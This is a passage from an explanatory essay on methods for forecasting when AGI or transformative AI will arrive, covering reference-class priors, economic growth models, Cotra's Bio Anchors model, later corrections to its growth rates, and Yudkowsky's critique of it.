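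Two analysts who know the future price of solar power exactly could still disagree about when it will transform the energy system. If one thinks this requires a price ten times lower than the other does, and the price falls by 10 per cent a year, their dates will be 23 years apart. More price data will not settle the disagreement, and the hindcasts provide no evidence that anyone can choose the right threshold. Disagreement about the threshold matters less when a trend is fast. The computation used to train the largest AI models grows roughly fivefold a year, and if that continues, a tenfold disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date by less than a year and a half.

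Forecasters could instead extrapolate a measure closer to what AI can do, such as the length of the tasks it can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks. Predicting transformative AI from that trend would take a smaller inference, but the measure has a shorter history than the price of a transistor, and its unit may be less stable. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit kept the same function throughout the record. A kilowatt-hour easily meets that condition, but an hour of work may not if the tasks used to measure it differ from those that matter for the forecast.

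Solar power also shows that a technology's cost can keep falling while its use grows more slowly than extrapolated. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth in solar energy and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a rough extrapolation without good error estimates, and warned that production departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does. In late 2026 solar is still far below that share, although panels have continued to get cheaper. Lafond and colleagues had noted that most published projections expected growth to slow, partly because the sun does not always shine and electricity is difficult to store, problems that a record of panel prices does not measure.

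## Forecasts of AGI from reference classes

Someone forecasting the price of solar panels can draw on decades of past prices, but AGI has no such record. A forecaster who wants to take an outside view must therefore use the record of something else, such as other research efforts or the long-run growth of the world economy. These forecasts use almost no information about how AI works.

### Laplace's rule of succession

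The simplest forecast uses only how long people have tried and failed to build AGI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The probability of another success after N in a row is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is called the rule of succession. Likewise, the probability of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2).

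Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually said to have begun in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year. The chance of 16 more failures, up to the end of 2036, is

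65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule would have given AI's founders a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent in their first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those odds in 1956. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. It falls to 83 per cent if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99 per cent if it lasts a month.

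### A starting probability from other research

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50 per cent with a lower first-trial probability based on reference classes. He called the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability someone holds before considering particular evidence, here everything known about AI's methods and achievements.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then in Davidson's standard version the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

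m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, which gives 16/81, or 20 per cent. Davidson preferred an N of 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

Davidson based his first-year chance of 1 in 300 on four reference classes. The most relevant, in his view, was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he used a more cautious figure of a 25 per cent chance within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. A second class was technology that transforms work and society. Davidson counted two such transformations in history and inferred that the annual chance should be below 1 in 130. The third was the transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. Giving each of them a first-year chance above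 1 in 100 would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.

The fourth class was notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved about 1 in 170 a year. This class had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least relevant, since proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He thought all four arguments were fairly weak, and that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for the first-trial probability, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, implies a 1.5 to 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

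A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objected that nobody can identify a "first trial" of AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials are only a way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might take. He also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These make early success much less likely, but when he held the chance of success in the first century fixed, the chance by 2036 rose only from 4.2 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. The result therefore depends much more on the first-trial probability than on the idea of repeated trials.

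### Counting researchers and computation

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson also tried counting effort instead of time. In one version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3 per cent a year, the long-run rate for American research, would have the same prospects as when he counted years. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, so AI research was getting through trials faster than such a field would.

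In another version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's overall estimate | 1% | 8% | 18% |

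For the overall central estimate, he gave the three kinds of trial equal initial weight and put 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. He chose the initial weights by intuition, then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. The same method gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100.

The version based on computation depends on a forecast of how much computation developers will use. Davidson assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to either $100 million or $100 billion. The lower figure implies about 2,200 times as much computation. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach that level in less than five years and the level implied by the higher figure in about nine. Part of the 15 per cent comes from estimates of the computation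 performed by brains and by evolution, which Davidson admitted was a departure from the spirit of his project. The highest of his three central figures therefore relies most on claims about what produces intelligence.

### Growth modes

Other outside views start from economic history. Robin Hanson described the past as a series of growth modes, periods in which the human economy doubled at a fairly steady rate. According to his figures, as Yudkowsky later quoted them, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farming societies doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Farming thus grew about 270 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows nearly 60 times as fast as farming did. If another transition brought a speed-up within that range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

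Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, also found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one took over. That is eight or nine doublings, which take 120 to 135 years at the present rate. In his June 1998 post *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he said the current mode had lasted about a century and concluded that the economy might move to a faster mode within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. His paper instead suggested a move within the next century to a doubling time of days.

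Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this, which is fair given how few transitions the reference class contains. The forecast has not yet failed, though more than half of its 50 years have passed without a new mode. The forecast also doesn't include a cause for the change, so using it to forecast AGI requires a further argument that AI will be the cause.

### Growth that heads for infinity

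Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single formula to the whole record instead of dividing it into modes. His data were estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, going back to 10,000 BCE. Leaving aside random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his model says that if y is output and s and B are constants, then

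growth rate of y = s·y^B

If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Roodman's preferred estimate of B was 0.55, which means each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many such doublings fit into a little over three times the length of the first, so output in the model becomes infinite on a definite date. The median date was 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. Other choices of data gave 2041 and 2060.

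Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest and could grow enormously or collapse. He did not expect infinite output, but he considered AI the most plausible cause of enormous growth.

The model fits recent decades poorly. For world output to reach infinity in 2047, the model's median date, it would first have to double in about nine years, but its previous doubling took 19. Since 1960, output has fallen further and further below what the model predicts. When Roodman used only the data up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the data through 2019 made it 16 years later, so it was still about three decades away.

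An earlier forecast of this type failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Soon afterwards birth rates began to fall around the world, and population growth slowed. The curve had fitted centuries of data, but the forecast depended on the assumption that a larger population would always grow faster. This structural error was not visible in the historical data.

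Economists have an explanation for the recent steadiness. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the most plausible models assume that new ideas get harder to find, so a growing population is needed just to keep growth constant. Those models are consistent with growth not having sped up since 1880, but they would still predict acceleration if higher output once again led to a larger population. An Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth argued that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration. However, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found from productivity data that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than exponentially.

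These researchers disagree about which part of history is relevant and which curve describes it, and the data for the distant past are too poor to settle the disagreement. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman remarked that because the data are so bad, sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than an informal debate.

### Reference class tennis

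Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued for years about whether an unprecedented event has a reference class. In the mailing-list exchange *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that an outside view needs many past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution. He argued that anything less is an analogy, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive." Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

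In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) called arguments over which comparison to use "reference class tennis". One LessWrong user had compared the idea of a technological singularity to prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson compared it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky suggested that one could just as well compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which little continued as before. Each comparison gives a different forecast, and whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their comparison was the right one.

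Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for students' essays, where the causes are much the same each time. But experiments on such cases do not show that someone with only a handful of growth transitions to compare should disregard arguments about how AI would improve itself. He preferred to reason about causes, even though this would yield only vague predictions without dates.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views differ in degree. Both rely on abstractions, and the important question is how well grounded those abstractions are. Outside views tend to use surface features that have proved useful before, while inside views use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky's argument depended on the concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improvement",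 so Hanson asked what those concepts left out and how accurate earlier predictions based on them had been.

Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to give a forecast based on a few growth transitions little weight, but not to ignore it. Hanson's question applies equally to the alternative, which is to reason about causes. Kelvin also reasoned about causes, and in far more detail, but his answer was wrong because of one untested assumption about the Earth's interior. Davidson partly meets Yudkowsky's objection by using several reference classes and publishing the range of answers they gave. He still had to judge which features of AGI made a class relevant, which involves some view of what kind of problem AGI is.

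### How Epoch rated the models

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the main forecasting models. Eight Epoch staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and the review averaged their ratings into weights that add up to 1.

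| Model | View | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Inside | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Growth transitions | Outside | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of research insights | Outside | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |

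The growth-transitions model, which builds on Hanson's work, estimates how many times the economy will double before the next growth mode begins. Using it to forecast AI requires a separate assumption about whether AI will cause that mode. The insights model relies on a guess about what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and on the assumption that the rest will come at a steady rate. The brain-emulation model forecasts when people will be able to scan and simulate a human brain. The review left out Roodman's work because that work contained no explicit forecast of AI.

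The outside-view models put the median date much later because they leave a large chance that AGI will take centuries. Epoch's staff gave more weight to inside-view models overall, but their individual weights varied widely, from 0.14 to 0.83 for Bio Anchors and from 0.08 to 0.50 for Davidson's priors. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these numbers too literally. The weights reflect what eight well-informed people found convincing in 2023, when none of the models had a track record on AGI.

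### What a prior can do

Davidson described his estimate as suitable for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He did not use evidence about what AI systems could do. His calendar-year calculation in 2020 would therefore have given the same 4 per cent whether AGI was ten years away or three hundred, so it contains no information about how close AGI was.

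AGI in Davidson's sense had still not arrived by late 2026. Adding six more failures to the calculation lowers the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370 and gives a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI in the ten years left until 2036. AI systems have improved greatly since 2020, but the calculation counts those six years only as failures. Davidson recognised that knowledge of the technology could also lower the estimate. His overall figure for 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 per cent if someone in 2021 could tell from the state of the technology that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

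The prior does help to show how much past failure should count. If the annual chance of AGI starts at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lowers it only to 1 in 364. The long pursuit of AGI without success therefore doesn't show that it is remote, although people sometimes argue that it does. In the calendar-year version, someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1 per cent in 2020 must have started with a median wait of more than 1,500 years. They may have had good reasons for that starting estimate, but it did not come from the failures since 1956. Past failure should lower forecasts more for people who started out thinking AGI would be easy.

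Nobody knows whether Davidson's method gives accurate probabilities. He suggested testing it with a hindcast, by applying it to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future research.

Someone who accepts the 8 per cent estimate can update it by judging how much more likely the present evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it were not. If the evidence would be three times as likely, the estimate rises to 21 per cent, and if ten times, to 47 per cent. Choosing between three and ten requires a model of how today's systems relate to AGI, which no reference class of older technologies can provide.

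## The Bio Anchors model and its record

Cotra built the Bio Anchors model at Open Philanthropy to estimate how far the AI systems of 2020 were from transformative AI (TAI). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used facts about brains and evolution to estimate the computation TAI would require, and gave a 10 per cent chance of TAI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt) cites a 2023 survey in which the model was the second most common basis for respondents' views on when TAI would arrive, after their own inside view.

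Many forecasters now expect TAI well before 2052. They can say fairly precisely where Cotra's calculation went wrong, because she wrote down every input.

### From a brain to a training run

Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs around 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

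Cotra began by estimating how much computation the brain does. Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Biological Anchors* that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which fires about once a second, and that each firing does roughly the work of one FLOP. This suggests that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, though the plausible range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Human inventions tend to be somewhat less efficient than their natural counterparts, so Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Existing neural networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. At that ratio, the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

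Running such a model is far cheaper than training it. Cotra estimated the training computation as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. Based on how existing networks behave, Cotra estimated α at about 0.8 and K at about 1,700, so a brain-sized model would need about two data points per parameter.

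H is the horizon length, the subjective time that one data point takes up, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model learning to predict the next word, but might take years for one learning to run a company. (METR's "time horizon" is a different measure, the length of the tasks an AI can complete.) If H is 8.8 hours, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's full simulation varied all the inputs and gave a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

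She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She argued that the horizon could be long because a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution refined that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take about as long to tell which of two similar models was the better learner. But a shorter horizon may be enough. Human experts can reward a step whose benefit comes only later, and a long piece of reasoning can be broken into short ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota became very strong with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20.

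### The six anchors

Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight for how likely it was to be the right one.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
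| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor assumes a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which totals only 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because machines learn much less efficiently than children. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, processed about a hundred lifetimes of reading and still could not do most jobs that involve language.

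The genome anchor relies on the fact that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, not among the brains themselves. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a model with one parameter per byte would need far less data to train than a brain-sized network. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that animals with neurons had existed for 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²¹ alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a tiny worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is the figure in her report. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives 10⁴⁵ instead. Ahuja and Schmidt later used the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun to estimate an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰.

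Cotra then ruled out any compute requirement below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷, because companies could already afford training runs somewhat larger than 10²³ FLOP and would have had a strong incentive to pay for them if such runs produced transformative AI. The adjustment removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

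Cotra set the weights by her own judgement and said that other people's might differ. The forecast depends heavily on them. Kokotajlo has said that the median date moves to about 2030 if he keeps her other inputs but uses a distribution of training requirements that he finds reasonable.

### When a developer could afford it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 3 × 10³⁴ would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Epoch AI and Alexander both summarise her assumptions:

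- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years for most anchors, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that algorithms would halve the computation required every two years and improve a thousandfold at most. In a simplified version of her calculation, algorithms have reached that limit by 2044, so the training run needs 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Computation is about 780 times cheaper than in 2020, which brings the cost to roughly $390 billion. The run first becomes affordable that year, when 1 per cent of American GDP is about $430 billion, assuming GDP grows by 3 per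 cent a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

Cotra did this for the whole range of each anchor and combined the results using her weights to get probabilities for 2031 and 2052. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of TAI in the near future, since regulation or other obstacles might delay it. She also thought it underestimated the chance later on, because researchers would have had time to find other approaches.

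These dates mark when enough computation becomes affordable, not when TAI arrives. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted that the model left out factors that were almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data. He used it to decide which probabilities were defensible. He could not see why anyone would put the chance of TAI by 2060 below 25 per cent, given the enormous training runs that developers would be able to afford by then. For 2036, he kept his 2016 estimate of at least 10 per cent and had little sympathy for estimates above 50 per cent. He also suspected that the model understated the case for TAI by 2036, because profitable AI might attract investment that sped up further progress.

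### Davidson's successor model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy modeled that possibility. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Davidson estimated that AI able to do all the work in the economy would take about 10³⁶ FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2022. Less capable systems would automate part of the work first. In his central case, going from 1 to 20 per cent of tasks takes 100 times as much effective compute, and going from 20 to 100 per cent takes 10,000 times as much again. In the model, chips and algorithms improve faster as AI takes over some of the work of improving them, and investors spend more on AI once they see what it is worth. All this happens within the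 current paradigm of training large neural networks. The model put full automation in the early 2040s, about ten years before Cotra's median for TAI.

### Faster growth than either forecast

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI, and Alexander used the comparison to assess Cotra's model as well. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the expected 30 per cent. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but physical computation grew somewhat faster than expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer, which neither forecaster had allowed for.

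The effect on dates is large because growth compounds. In 2020 the medium-horizon anchor was about twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Years to cross | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | about 2.5 | 30.2 | 2050 |
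| Assumed rate, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| The same, with only algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Measured rate | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra cannot have assumed a rate of 3.6 for the whole period, because that would put the crossing ten years before her median. Her assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms after 2025 multiply out to only about 2.5. Crox also gave 2.5 as the rate in Davidson's original model, and put the measured rate at 12. The size of the error depends on which years and estimates are compared, but it was large on any of these figures.

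Crox then reran Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. The measured growth rates account for only part of this change, although Alexander attributes it to them. On their own, they moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes a fixed gap in compute between automating 1 per cent and 100 per cent of tasks, so this judgement also lowered the compute needed for full automation, from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. After Crox allowed for limits on money and researchers, his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030.

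The 2.5 per cent was a rough judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent reasonable. His date therefore relies on an estimate of what current AI can do, whereas Cotra's relied on biology. Alexander notes that 2030 is close to what many people now expect, but those people have seen the same trends, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The error in the growth rate is already clear, but nobody can yet say whether 2030 is a better forecast than 2052.

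### One study of image classifiers

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image-recognition systems published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, a leading system from 2012, on a standard set of photographs called ImageNet. The best system from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six systems, the computation required halved about every 16 months.

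Cotra also noted that software for a class of mathematical optimisation problems had improved at a similar rate over 21 years. She knew of a 2013 review of progress in six other areas but did not examine it in detail. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, thought the review's findings were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress than the study had found, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but they could not do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. These reasons were reasonable, but assuming slower progress made the forecast less accurate.

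Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She said the adjustment left a great deal of room for judgement, and she expected many readers to want to change it.

Cotra's adjustment caused less than half of the error. In the image study, the requirement halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 per cent a year. If she had used that rate unchanged, crossing twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years, compared with 21.6 at the rate she assumed and 13.1 at the measured rate for algorithms. Her adjustment accounts for 3.6 years of the 8.5-year difference, and her reliance on the image study accounts for the other 4.9.

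Alexander argues that progress looks slow on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Scale may also matter, because many past improvements to language models helped more in larger training runs, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Matching AlexNet takes little computation, so a study of that task would largely miss these gains.

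This is also a problem for the idea of effective compute. If the value of a new algorithm depends on the size of the training run, no single number can convert all computation in 2025 into its equivalent in 2020. The measured gains are also hard to trace to particular inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a two- or threefold gain to one well-known technique that uses only part of a network for each input, and a combined gain of less than 1.5-fold to five others. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is therefore much less certain than the figures for spending or hardware prices.

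### The limit on algorithmic progress

Alexander argues that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. He overlooks her limit on total improvement. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach the thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in just over six years, although Cotra meant it to cover all progress until 2100.

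In the simplified calculation, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress but keeping its limit leaves the date at 2044, when the training run becomes affordable, because algorithms reach the limit by 2040 even at the slower rate. Removing the limit as well brings the date forward to 2033. Someone who tested the model by changing only the rate could therefore have concluded that algorithmic progress hardly affected the date.

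In 2022, Alexander ran the model with his own assumptions. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 1.5 years and gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, both of which favour earlier dates. He also assumed that computation would get cheaper more slowly and cut the maximum budget to 0.1 per cent of GDP, both of which favour later dates. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but this doesn't show that the model is stable, because some of his changes cancelled each other out.

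### What the critics saw

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computation gets cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even as much as evolution used. He added that some of Cotra's results depended on her forecast of algorithmic progress, which she had barely researched and had based on one paper about image classifiers.

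Hardware prices have fallen about as fast as Cotra assumed, so Moore's law did not make her dates look late. Nostalgebraist's aside proved more important than his main objection, because in it he had pointed to the number that turned out to be most wrong. He was also right that a model with many parts can depend on one or two numbers. Yudkowsky separately objected to the method as a whole.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He was right, although he had two more years of data than she did. He also thought the model's range of dates was too narrow, because it used single values for the rates at which algorithms improved and computation got cheaper. Nearly all of the spread in Cotra's dates came from uncertainty about how much computation TAI would need.

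This explains why the model gave only about an 8 per cent chance of TAI before 2030. On Cotra's assumptions, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10²⁸ FLOP, and better algorithms would make that equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Only the lifetime anchor, which has a 5 per cent weight, has a median below that. The rest of the 8 per cent came from the low end of the short-horizon anchor.

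Changing only one input at a time would not have made 2030 a likely date. A budget ten times larger would have raised the total to 10³⁰ FLOP, still a tenth of the short-horizon anchor's median. Faster algorithmic progress would have had about the same effect, because Cotra capped the overall improvement at a hundredfold for the two anchors that require the least compute. If algorithms had improved threefold each year with no cap, the total would have been about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which is 50 times the short-horizon median and not far below the genome anchor's median.

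Hobbhahn proposed giving the rates a range of values too. Uncertainty about a growth rate matters more the further ahead one looks, as Farmer and Lafond found with technology costs. After ten years, improving threefold a year gives more than 4,000 times the total improvement of 1.3-fold a year. If Cotra had included both rates and had not limited the total improvement, she would have put much more probability on dates around 2030. But the study she relied on showed progress of only 1.7-fold a year, so a range that reached threefold would have gone well beyond her evidence.

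## Yudkowsky's objection to Bio Anchors and the replies

Correcting Cotra's growth rates fixes her forecast only if her model has the right form. Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* that it does not. The essay is an imagined conversation that begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec and ends in 2020 with OpenPhil, a character who represents Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky tells them both that forecasters cannot use facts about brains and evolution to work out when AGI will arrive, however careful they are.

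### The argument

His reasoning has four premises:

1. Brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses says little about the amount an AI will need.
2. The computation that AGI requires depends on how much people know about building it, and nobody can say how much any given level of knowledge requires.
3. Researchers look for cheaper methods, so over several decades they will find a new paradigm before anyone can afford to succeed by brute force.
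4. People have been making estimates of this kind since 1988, and the estimates have failed.

He concludes that a biological estimate gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation sounds more sensible only because people know less about how they use it.

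Karnofsky replied later that month. He said he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had reached roughly an insect's abilities at roughly an insect's power. Computation has a record like that, since AI systems improve in a regular way as developers add more of it. This answers the comparison with watts well, but it only shows that more computation helps. Cotra still needed to know how much would be enough, and she took that figure from the brain, so Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to it.

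Yudkowsky's second premise is that the date of AGI depends on the available hardware, on what people know about building minds, and on how much hardware a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only for the available hardware. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of this law could not predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the current minimum.

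Cotra allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected by applying that rate to the past. From 2006 to 2021 it gives about a fiftyfold improvement, so a researcher using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with fifty times its computation. He did not believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers.

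A chess comparison in Christiano's comments on Yudkowsky's essay helps to show what is wrong. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware could have won it for well under a thousandth of the cost, so by this measure hardware had contributed more. But software had contributed far more to reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not have reached it with any amount of computation.

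Cotra's evidence from image classifiers was of the first kind, since it measured how much less computation it took to match a system from 2012. Her forecast needed the second kind, because it depended on how much computation the algorithms of 2020 would need to do something no AI had yet done. If adding computation stopped improving those algorithms before they could do it, no amount would be enough.

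In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman defended her emphasis on hardware. Computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few, so he thought computation explained more of the progress and forecasters should focus mostly on it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied that a constant number of researchers can keep producing better algorithms, so slow growth in their number does not mean algorithms matter little.

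The third premise comes from the history of AI. When Moravec was writing in 1988, programmers mostly wrote an AI program and ran it. He could not have known that developers would later use far more computation to train a system than to run it, so he left training out. As late as 2007, the winning entry in a Netflix machine-learning contest averaged the results of 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to improve a single model by using more computation.

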